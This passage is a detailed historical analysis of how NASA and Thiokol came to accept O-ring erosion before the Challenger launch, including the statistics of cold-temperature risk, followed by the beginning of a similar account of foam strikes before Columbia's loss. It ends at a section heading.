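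In September 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the metal at the joint bent apart. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), reports that the joint opened by up to 0.052 inch at the primary O-ring. Engineers called this movement joint rotation. It threatened the secondary ring most, because a ring can't seal against metal that has moved away from it.

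Thiokol's engineers reasonably answered that they had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and that the rings leaked only in the last few, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of Marshall's official history. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, was not convinced and wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Over the next 15 months, Ray and John Miller, the head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, sent their superiors two memos in which they warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", and reported that the secondary ring could come completely away from its seat. A seal manufacturer whom Ray visited thought NASA was asking the ring to do more than its makers intended.

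Marshall's managers kept the design, mainly because full-scale motors kept firing on the test stand without leaking. They were already arguing from past success, and the test firings differed from flights. The motors lay on their sides, and before each firing engineers crawled inside and packed extra putty into any gaps, which nobody did on a flight motor. In 1980, before the first launch, a NASA review committee asked for more full-scale tests, including firings at propellant temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that the tests it had already done or scheduled were enough.

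### One seal or two

In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that it had a backup and that both would have to fail to put the crew or vehicle at risk. But according to the entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. Tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal, and on December 17 they changed the classification to Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the Shuttle.

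The program's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so NASA now needed a waiver, a formal decision to fly despite the requirement. L. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

Under the new label, NASA no longer formally counted the secondary ring as a safety margin, but its managers continued to rely on it. Lawrence Mulloy, who took over the booster project at Marshall in November 1982, believed that the ring would work except in a worst case, when small errors in the dimensions of the parts all added up the wrong way. Judson Lovingood, who gave Feynman the 1 in 100,000 figure for the engines, and Glynn Lunney, then the Shuttle program's manager, thought much the same. The waiver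 contained no such qualification. The commission notes in another chapter of its report, *The Silent Safety Program*, that Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

The case for keeping the design also relied on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a similar joint but only one O-ring. George Morefield, an engineer who knew the Titan's history, told Mulloy in March 1984 that it had flown over a thousand such joints without a failure, but he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Even if the joints had been identical, the rule of three would have put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3% per joint, or 1.8% per flight for the Shuttle's six field joints.

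### From no erosion to acceptable erosion

On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, a primary O-ring eroded by 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the accident. Engineers concluded that a narrow jet of gas had come through a hole in the putty and hit the ring. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and no one raised it at headquarters in the next Flight Readiness Review, the series of meetings that ran from the contractor up through Marshall and the Houston program office to NASA's top managers.

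The field joints had no further problems for two years. Then in February 1984, on the tenth flight, STS 41-B, O-rings eroded in one field joint and in one nozzle joint, where the nozzle attaches to the booster. NASA had to justify continuing to fly, and it did so by comparing two numbers.

Thiokol calculated that a jet could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a primary ring, because the jet stops once gas has filled the small space in front of the ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the motor's maximum pressure. Because the calculated maximum was smaller than that cut, Marshall's staff recorded that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". Headquarters accepted the argument on March 30.

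*The Challenger Accident* describes this as a new performance standard, in which Marshall replaced "no erosion" with "acceptable erosion" up to a numerical limit. This was a better argument than pointing to earlier flights, because it rested on a physical reason why the damage should stop and a test of what the ring could survive. But the margin was only about 5%, so a small error in either number would have removed it.

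When the commission asked Mulloy how wide the margin was, he gave a much larger figure. Later hot-gas tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, and dividing this by the 0.053 inch from the second flight gives a factor of about two and a half. A chart in the hearing record of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) also compares the laboratory tests with "observed erosion" and gives a factor of two. Dividing by the observed erosion assumes that the worst damage so far is the worst possible, and Thiokol had calculated a maximum because that assumption wasn't safe.

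In April 1984, NASA headquarters told Marshall to review the sealing of the joints, and Marshall asked Thiokol to find the cause of the erosion. Thiokol's answer was due at the end of May 1984 but arrived in August 1985.

### Feynman on safety factors and fitted curves

Officials sometimes described the margin as "a safety factor of three", because erosion had gone a third of the way to the ring's center and a ring in a cutting test had failed only when the cut reached the center. Feynman objected that this misused the term. Engineers may build a bridge to hold three times the load they expect, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three even though it's still standing. Likewise, any erosion of the O-rings was a sign that something was wrong.

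O-ring erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody could say why. When erosion went a third of the way through a ring, engineers therefore couldn't rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. A crack that deep might leave a real margin if engineers understood it and knew that it always stopped there.

NASA replied with the mathematical model. Feynman accepted the part that calculated how much heat a jet of gas would deliver to the ring. But to estimate how much rubber that heat would erode, the modelers had plotted data from a similar material on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. The slope was 0.58, so they assumed that erosion grew as heat raised to the power 0.58, which means that doubling the heat increases erosion by about half. Feynman wrote of this method, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" The data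 points were scattered around the line, some at twice the predicted value and some at half.

If real erosion can be twice what the formula gives, a predicted 0.090 inch could be 0.180 inch, well beyond the 0.125 inch that rings had survived in tests. The strength of the jet was also uncertain, because it depended on the holes in the putty. Mulloy had not known about the scatter before Feynman raised it at a closed hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986). He said the model agreed well with Thiokol's tests, but couldn't say how accurate it was.

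Feynman also asked Mulloy why, if one flight had barely survived unexpected damage, the damage should not be a little worse the next time. Mulloy answered that the calculated maximum was meant to cover this. Marshall's managers therefore believed they had a physical limit, and were not simply assuming that the future would resemble the past. Their mistake was to trust that limit too much, since the calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal.

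### A ring that never sealed

In January 1985, on flight 51-C, hot gas got past the primary rings of two field joints before they sealed, and heated a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's expert on the seals, described the process as a race, because the gas erodes a ring while the ring is still moving into place. In a detailed 18-page analysis for Marshall, Thiokol suggested for the first time that cold had made the problem worse, and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The analysis was reduced to a single chart for headquarters. The chart listed "limited exposure and redundancy" as the reasons for accepting the risk, although NASA had reclassified the joint two years earlier as having no dependable backup.

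Flight 51-B, in April 1985, did more damage. When Thiokol's engineers took the left nozzle joint apart in June, they found that the primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inch. Gas had passed it and eroded the secondary ring, which still sealed the joint.

| O-ring | Predicted maximum erosion (inches) | Worst erosion found | Depth at which a ring still sealed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
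| Field joint, primary | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.095, later 0.125 |
| Nozzle joint, primary (51-B) | 0.070 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| Nozzle joint, secondary (51-B) | 0.004, later 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.125 |

Erosion of the primary ring was more than twice the predicted maximum, and erosion of the secondary ring was eight times the predicted maximum. In *The Silent Safety Program*, the commission calculated that the same ratio of actual to predicted erosion in the primary ring of a field joint would mean a loss of 0.225 inch, or about four-fifths of the ring's thickness.

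Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers concluded that the model had been right about the case it covered, but that it didn't cover a primary ring that never sealed. Such a ring leaves a larger space for the gas to fill, so the gas flows for longer and burns away more rubber. When they extended the model to include this, it gave a maximum erosion of 0.075 inch for the secondary ring. Rings had survived 0.125 inch of erosion in tests, so they judged the joint safe. They also thought that the primary ring had probably been faulty from the start, and that the check crews made after assembly had missed it.

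Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed analysis of the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joint. Mulloy's distinction is fair, since the prediction covered only rings that seal and a ring that didn't seal can't disprove it. But NASA had used the prediction as a limit on what could happen in flight, so it needed good reason to believe that the rings would always seal.

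The secondary ring's survival in the nozzle joint was also weak evidence that a secondary ring would hold in a field joint. The nozzle joint was stiffer, and its secondary ring stayed in contact with the metal. In a field joint, rotation could lift the metal off the ring. In an interview two years after the accident, quoted in *The Challenger Accident*, Mulloy said that if there was a "fatal error" in engineering judgment, it was accepting the damage on 51-B.

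### The check that made holes in the putty

Crews tested an assembled joint by pumping gas into the space between its two rings and checking whether the pressure held. Putty could hold back the gas even when the primary ring leaked, so a leaking ring could pass the test. Engineers therefore raised the pressure from 50 psi to 100 and then to 200, enough to break through the putty if the ring did not seal. But the test gas often blew holes in the putty, and these holes produced the jets of hot gas that eroded the rings.

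The damage became more frequent as the pressure went up. In the nozzle joints, by the count that the commission's executive director, Alton Keel, put to Mulloy at the hearing, engineers had found problems on one of eight flights at 50 psi, five of eight at 100 psi and seven of eight at 200 psi. If the pressure made no difference, a split at least as uneven as the one between the 50 psi and 200 psi flights would come up by chance only about once in 200 times. In the field joints, the commission's flight-by-flight list shows damage or heating on one of the first nine flights, and on six of the next 15, all of them after the change to 200 psi. (Its text says more than half.)

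Mulloy objected that other things had changed too. NASA had switched to a different manufacturer's putty and changed how crews applied it, and reused segments might no longer be perfectly round. His objection is a good reason not to blame the pressure alone, but also a reason to give less weight to the earlier flights as evidence about the later ones.

Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew that the check could make holes, but they accepted this because they considered an undetected bad ring the greater danger. After 51-B, they made the 200 psi check their main remedy for the nozzle joint. Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at headquarters, left the July 1985 review believing that the higher pressure would minimize or eliminate the erosion. By then, according to *The Silent Safety Program*, crews had used that pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded.

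### A launch constraint that stopped no launches

In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Under Marshall's rules, this barred launches until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy had the authority both to impose and to lift the constraint, and he then waived it for six flights in a row, from 51-F in July 1985 to 61-C in January 1986. Marshall put no constraint on the field joint.

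When the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked what a constraint meant, Mulloy said it required him to present the latest damage at the Flight Readiness Review and show whether it was "within our experience base". In practice, then, a measure meant to block launches only required managers to review the damage. Mulloy acknowledged that he had never used the words "launch constraint" in his presentations to higher levels, and the commission found that managers in Houston and at headquarters did not know about the constraint.

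Mulloy was capable of stopping a launch. After the eighth flight showed severe nozzle erosion, some people wanted to launch the ninth with the nozzles already installed. Mulloy refused, and the launch slipped by about two months while crews took the vehicle off the pad and replaced one of the nozzles. He treated the O-rings differently because he believed he already had an adequate explanation for their erosion and a margin of safety.

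The constraint then disappeared from the paperwork. Marshall's engineering director, James Kingsbury, wanted fewer long-standing problems left open, and in December 1985 Thiokol, which was still looking for a fix, asked NASA to close the O-ring items. When Rogers asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had proposed this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall entered the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the solid rocket motor under him, testified that the entry was a mistake and that they had never approved it.

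Because of the mistaken entry, nobody flagged the constraint in the review for Challenger's flight, and there is no record of a seventh waiver. The mistake probably didn't change the outcome. Mulloy told the commission that he still considered the constraint in force and had in effect waived it again, for the same reasons as before.

### "Within the data base"

By late 1985, managers brought O-ring damage to the top-level reviews as a problem only if it was worse than any they had seen before. They described the rest as "within the data base", which Wear defined as previous test and flight experience. Each damaged ring that NASA accepted therefore widened the range of damage that needed no further discussion.

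*The Challenger Accident* traces how O-ring problems were described from flight to flight. In September, Marshall reported the erosion on 51-I to headquarters as "within experience base". On 61-A, in October, gas got past the primary rings of two field joints. Mulloy described this at a review as "within previously accepted experience", although the commission found no mention of it there. The next flight, 61-B, had erosion in both nozzle joints, but headquarters was told there had been no anomalies. Mulloy later explained that erosion no longer counted as an anomaly because NASA had accepted it and expected it.

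Headquarters also heard "no anomalies" about 61-C on January 15, 1986, at the review that certified Challenger's last flight. Mission 61-C had launched only three days earlier, and Mulloy testified that crews did not take its joints apart until after the review. They then found erosion in a field joint. NASA was now launching so often that it could certify a flight before it knew whether the previous flight's O-rings had eroded.

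Rogers called the phrase "slick" and complained that managers could use a near accident as a reason for accepting the next one. It was also unclear which experience the phrase referred to. An engineer might mean a certain depth of erosion, a type of joint, or the conditions at launch, and a flight could be within past experience on one of these but far outside it on another. On the night before Challenger's last launch, NASA and Thiokol disagreed about which experience counted.

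### The warnings from Thiokol

On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the company had been wrong to "fly without fear of failure" while it looked for a solution. He warned that if a primary ring in a field joint failed to seal, as the nozzle ring had on 51-B, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring might not keep up with the opening gap. A failure could kill the crew. According to Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, his boss stamped the memo "company private" and very few people saw it before he read it to the commission.

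NASA headquarters did hear much of this from other sources. On August 19 Thiokol and Marshall briefed it on every known case of erosion and said that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical". They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the 200 psi check and met two other conditions. They reported that only five of 111 primary rings in field joints had eroded. This made the damage look rare, but each flight depended on six such rings, and the count did not show how bad the next case might be. The commission judged the briefing detailed enough that NASA should have fixed the problem before flying again.

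Thiokol set up a task force, which had proposed 43 possible changes to the field joint by the end of August. Marshall had already ordered 72 new case segments with a metal lip that would limit joint rotation. But a permanent fix was more than two years away, and Thiokol assigned few people to the work. In October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, opened a report on the task force with "HELP!" and wrote that the group was "constantly being delayed by every possible means".

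Marshall's officials later said that they had never seen these memos and that no engineer at Thiokol had told them it was unsafe to fly. *The Challenger Accident* argues on such grounds that the commission oversimplified events, since the managers had studied the joint and sincerely believed it was safe. The record largely supports this account of what they believed, but their confidence rested on a backup they had officially stopped relying on and on a calculated limit that one ring had already exceeded.

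Mulloy testified that nobody had suggested to him that NASA stop flying until it had fixed the joint. Ebeling had told colleagues on the task force that Thiokol shouldn't ship any more motors until the joint was fixed. When a commissioner asked Ebeling whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

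## The decision to launch Challenger in the cold

Ebeling's concerns reached NASA on January 27, 1986. The agency had called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and moved it to 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties. The booster joints would be at about 31°F, compared with 53°F on the coldest earlier flight, 51-C in January 1985. NASA and Thiokol had to decide what 24 flights at 53°F or above implied about a launch 22 degrees colder.

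### The teleconference

Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah that afternoon. Testimony in the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* describes much of what followed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature and wanted them, rather than the program managers, to make the decision. By 8:45 that evening, Thiokol had faxed its charts to NASA, and people in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy Space Center in Florida were on a conference call.

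Boisjoly's argument was mainly physical. Cold hardens the rubber O-ring and thickens the grease around it, so the ring moves into place more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The secondary ring could probably still stop a leak in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but its chances then fell as the joint opened. A slow primary ring might therefore leave too little time for the secondary ring to work. Boisjoly's flight evidence came from 51-C, where hot gas had blackened the grease behind two primary rings, in one case over 110 degrees of the booster's circumference.

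Someone on the line objected that gas had also passed the primary rings on 61-A, which had launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on 51-C was darker and that there was much more of it. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, and Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, supported him.

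George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy argued that the secondary ring would seal if the primary was slow, and that Thiokol's data did not change NASA's reasons for flying. He also recalled objecting that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. NASA, he recalled saying, might have to wait until April.

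The existing rules set no minimum joint temperature, but all 24 of those flights had launched at 53°F or above. Their success therefore couldn't show that a colder launch was safe, so it was no evidence against the new rule. The flights also included launches in November, January and February, so NASA had little reason to fear that the rule would force a wait until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's people talked among themselves for about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. According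 to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

The managers reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. The factor of three fits 51-C, where the erosion was 0.038 inch deep, but not the deeper erosion on the second Shuttle flight. When the call resumed, nobody objected to the new recommendation. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program's manager, but didn't mention the dispute. Moore never heard about it either.

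### The burden of proof

Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly also thought the usual roles had been reversed. Feynman pointed out that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, because five of the six field joints held the next day.

Marshall's managers disputed parts of this account. Hardy thought the discussion was like many others before launches, and Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Whatever Marshall intended, the outcome probably depended on who had the burden of proof. Experts at both organizations were looking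 at inconclusive data, which was enough to stop a launch if NASA had to show that it was safe, but not if Thiokol had to show that it was unsafe.

### Tests in the cold

Marshall did have some evidence from lower temperatures. In two tests at 30°F, a full-size O-ring had sealed under gas pressure that rose as it would in a motor. Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without finding O-ring damage. But the tests at 30°F used a laboratory device rather than a real joint, and crews had repaired the putty by hand before the ground firings.

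McDonald understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy answered that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this interpretation "asinine", because such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours in extreme cold. Under Mulloy's interpretation, a motor could meet the limit however cold its O-rings were.

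Thiokol had also measured how cold affected the rubber. In bench tests in early 1985, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at about the speed a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol reported these results to Marshall that August.

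These tests confirmed Boisjoly's mechanism and showed that the ring's recovery slowed at least 250-fold between 75 and 50°F. They didn't give a temperature at which a joint would fail. A joint finishes opening in about 0.6 seconds, too fast for even a ring at 75°F to follow unaided, yet most flights at such temperatures had no field-joint damage. In flight, gas pressure helps push the ring into place. Nobody had flight experience to show whether gas pressure could make up for the ring's slower recovery at 31°F.

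### The flights without damage

In its final fax to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of those data. Its introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, includes a plot of the seven flights with field-joint damage. The flight at 53°F had three damaged rings, one of them a secondary ring. The flights at 57, 58, 63, 70 and 70°F had one each, and the flight at 75°F had two. The points form a rough U, so people on the call saw no evidence of a temperature effect in the flight history.

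The plot leaves out all the flights without damage. It can show how much damage the damaged flights had, but not how often damage occurred at each temperature. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had made the same mistake on the night before the launch, when they compared only flights with damage. Including the other flights changes the picture:

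| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage | Damaged primary rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

The commission counted damage on three of 20 warmer flights, but one of the 20 was STS-4, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the analyst chooses the line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data. Cherry adds that if 61-A had had one damaged ring instead of two, people might have seen signs that cold was harmful even in the incomplete plot, which showed only the seven damaged flights.

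Among the 15 flights leak-checked at 200 psi, all four cold ones had damage, but only two of the 11 warmer ones did. Comparing flights at the same pressure matters because all four cold flights came after crews had raised it to 200 psi, so the higher pressure could be an alternative explanation for their damage.

The pattern is weaker if the nozzle joints are also counted. Ten of the 19 warmer flights then have damage, and chance alone would put all four cold flights among the damaged ones about one time in nine. An engineer in 1986 had good reason to look at the field joints separately, because Thiokol had already identified their lack of a good secondary seal as the most critical problem. But the pattern was less obvious then than it is to someone who knows which joint failed.

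### From damaged rings to the loss of the Shuttle

Dalal and colleagues asked what the earlier flights would have predicted for a launch at 31°F. Each of the 23 inspected flights had six primary field-joint rings, which makes 138 rings, nine of them damaged. Let p(t) be the chance that a ring suffers damage at temperature t. A straight line through the data would eventually give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

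ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = a + bt,

which is the same as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

The analyst chooses the values of a and b that make the observed record most probable. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* repeats the fit and finds a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156, so each 1°F drop raises the odds of damage by about 12%. The predicted chance of damage to each ring is 2.7% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. At 31°F, the model predicts damage to about five of the six rings.

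This model assumes that damage to each of the six rings on a flight is independent of damage to the others at a given temperature. To avoid that assumption, Dalal and colleagues also fitted a version based only on whether a flight had any damage, and again found strong evidence of a temperature effect.

A Shuttle can survive damage to a ring. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit multiplied the probabilities of the steps that could lead from ring damage to the loss of a Shuttle. At 31°F, it estimated a 95% chance that a primary ring would erode, a 29% chance that gas would then get past it, and a 29% chance that this gas would erode the secondary ring. If the eroded secondary ring then had a 50% chance of failing, as Boisjoly's "jump ball" suggests, the chance that at least one of the six joints would fail is about 20%, with a 90% interval from 2% to 22%.

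Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F. If NASA had waited until the joints were at 60°F, their estimate would have been lower, at 2% or more.

### Predicting beyond the coldest flight

The 23 flights covered a range of 28 degrees, from 53 to 81°F, and Challenger launched at 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest of them. Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal (1991) debated the difficulty of extrapolating that far in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*. Curves that fit the flights about equally well can give different predictions at 31°F.

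Models that fit the flights about equally well can give very different predictions for 31°F. A simple model assigns each ring one fixed chance of damage below 65°F and another above it, estimated from the flight record as 21% and 3.5%. It fits the flights slightly better than the logistic curve does, partly because the dividing line was picked to suit the data, but at 31°F it predicts a 21% chance of damage per ring instead of 82%. The slope of the logistic model is also uncertain. The 95% range for b implies that cooling from 53 to 31°F could multiply the odds of damage by anything from 1.7 to 97. The committee's estimate of 95% for erosion had a 90% interval from 50% to 100%.

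Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the extrapolation "enormous" and argue that models like logistic regression are inherently unsuited to forecasting outside the range of the data. Their Bayesian model uses experts' judgments about how O-rings behave in the cold. It produces several probabilities of damage to a primary ring, each assuming a different strength of the temperature effect, and decision makers choose among them with the experts' help.

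This seems a better approach to the launch than relying on one fitted curve. The flight data alone can't rule out that the effect of cold levels off below 63°F, but the bench tests gave engineers good reason to doubt that it does. The 13% estimate is best read as one plausible figure within a wide range.

### Whether a better chart would have helped

Edward Tufte, an expert on data display, blamed the engineers' charts for failing to make the danger clear. His main complaint, according to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*, was that the charts listed O-ring damage by launch date instead of by temperature. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, Tufte (2022) plots a damage index for every launch against temperature. His chart extends down to the forecast of 26 to 29°F, which makes it obvious how much colder the forecast was than the temperature at any earlier launch.

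Boisjoly and three co-authors rejected this criticism in a lecture, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996), and later in an article (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002). They objected that Tufte had blamed the engineers without first establishing what they knew. *A path for redesign as critique in visualization* (FlowingData, 2015) reports a related objection from Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who noted that Tufte already knew the answer and which variables mattered.

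The testimony also supports the engineers. Boisjoly worried about gas getting past a primary ring before it sealed, and in the field joints this had happened on only two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. Even with all the other flights included, a chart of these cases would have been weak evidence that temperature mattered. If it made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the two flights was among the four coldest. To be persuasive, a chart also had to count rings that had sealed but had erosion or heat damage.

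Tufte was right that the flights without damage belonged in the analysis. But the engineers had only about six hours to prepare that day. Thiokol had first reported almost a year earlier that cold made hot gas more likely to get past a primary ring, yet the commission found that neither Thiokol nor Marshall had carefully analyzed the flight history. A better chart probably wouldn't have satisfied managers who wanted proof, either. According to *The Challenger disaster*, Mulloy still called the data "totally inconclusive" years later.

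### What the evidence supported that night

Someone who distrusted extrapolation could still have estimated the risk by assuming that cooling below 63°F did no further harm. On the four coldest flights, four of the 24 primary rings had eroded. Combining this rate with the committee's figures for the later steps and a 1 in 4 chance that an eroded secondary ring fails gives about a 2% chance of losing the Shuttle. That is 2,000 times the official figure of 1 in 100,000 for a booster failure, and it probably understates the danger because it leaves out the effect of the last 30 degrees of cooling.

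The case for Thiokol's exact limit was weaker. The engineers chose 53°F because a flight had survived at that temperature, which was itself an argument from past success. That flight also had the worst leakage of hot gas past the primary rings. McDonald could see why Marshall questioned the limit, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the temperature of the coldest ground firing. Tests first run after the accident suggest that 53°F was about right. In the tests reported in *The Cause of the Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, rings squeezed as tightly as those in the failed joint sealed consistently only at 55°F and above.

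The evidence available on January 27 showed a risk of at least a few percent that a joint would fail. It could not show that one would fail, and failure may well have been less likely than not, but a risk of that size was ample reason to wait for warmer weather. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later the next day.

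## How foam strikes came to be accepted before Columbia's last flight

Debris from the external tank damaged the Shuttle's heat shield on its first flight, in April 1981, seven months before engineers found the first eroded O-ring. NASA replaced the broken tiles and flew again, and did much the same after later flights for almost 22 years. On January 16, 2003, 82 seconds into the launch of STS-107, a piece of foam about 20 inches long broke off the tank and made a hole in Columbia's left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside.

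### A tank that should have shed nothing

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Bare metal that cold would have collected thick ice, which could break off and hit the orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew. Foam insulation prevented the ice, but pieces of the foam came off too. Machines sprayed on most of the foam in a layer an inch or two thick. Workers sprayed and carved the two bipod ramps by hand. These foam ramps covered the fittings where a pair of struts held the front of the orbiter to the tank.

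According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, except material that normally wears away in the heat of ascent. Because the designers expected no serious debris, they required the heat shield to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from a foot. Reinforced carbon-carbon panels protected the front edge of each wing, where re-entry is hottest. The Board found that the specification explicitly exempted these panels from having to withstand debris or ice, on the grounds that neither would be a threat during launch.

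After the first flight, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear Columbia for launch if they had known how much debris to expect. Foam loss continued, and pictures show it on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Orbiters came home with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

At the Challenger hearings in 1986, Arnold Aldrich, then the Shuttle program's manager, cited the handling of foam strikes as an example of how well the program managed risk. Pieces of foam up to a foot long had damaged an orbiter, and a camera had confirmed where they came from. NASA and its contractor had then discussed how much damage they could accept and repair.

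### From safety problem to maintenance matter

The left bipod ramp lost foam on at least seven flights:

| Flight | Date | Foam lost from the ramp (inches) | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 × 12 | Repaired the tiles; later made the ramp less steep |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 across | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 × 10 | One office accepted the risk, another saw no safety issue |
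| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 × 4 | None; nobody noticed |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 3 × 1 | None; nobody noticed |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 12 × 5 × 4 | Ordered a study, due after the next launch |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | About 20 × 10 × 6 | Judged the damage a repair job |

NASA normally recorded a loss of foam as an in-flight anomaly, which it had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next launch. After STS-7, managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the papers certifying the next flight didn't mention correcting the cause. Foam lost on STS-50 left the largest area of tile damage in the program's history, 9 inches long but only half an inch deep. The office responsible for how the Shuttle's parts worked together called this an "accepted flight risk", and the office in charge of the tank said it was not a safety issue.

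Under NASA's own definitions, "accepted risk" and "no safety-of-flight issue" were incompatible labels. An accepted risk was a real threat that engineers understood, could not eliminate and considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no threat to the crew or vehicle. Foam shedding didn't qualify as an accepted risk, because it recurred on most flights and nobody fully understood it. It didn't qualify for the second label either, because nobody had done the engineering analysis needed to show that it was harmless.

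In 1993, after two more flights with foam damage, managers closed the anomalies by calling the damage "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had already experienced, analyzed and understood. The rules also let the program approve an out-of-limits result as in-family if it had happened before. People increasingly discussed foam as a "turnaround" issue, one that affected how long technicians needed to prepare the orbiter for its next flight.

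STS-45, in March 1992, was the first mission NASA launched with a foam anomaly from the previous flight still open. During the flight something gouged a 1.9-by-1.6-inch area of a carbon panel on the right wing. NASA closed the anomaly over the gouge as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still worried two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found man-made metal in the panel but didn't identify the source. The gouge indicated that debris could damage the panels, but it wasn't evidence that foam could.

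### The lost tile on STS-27R

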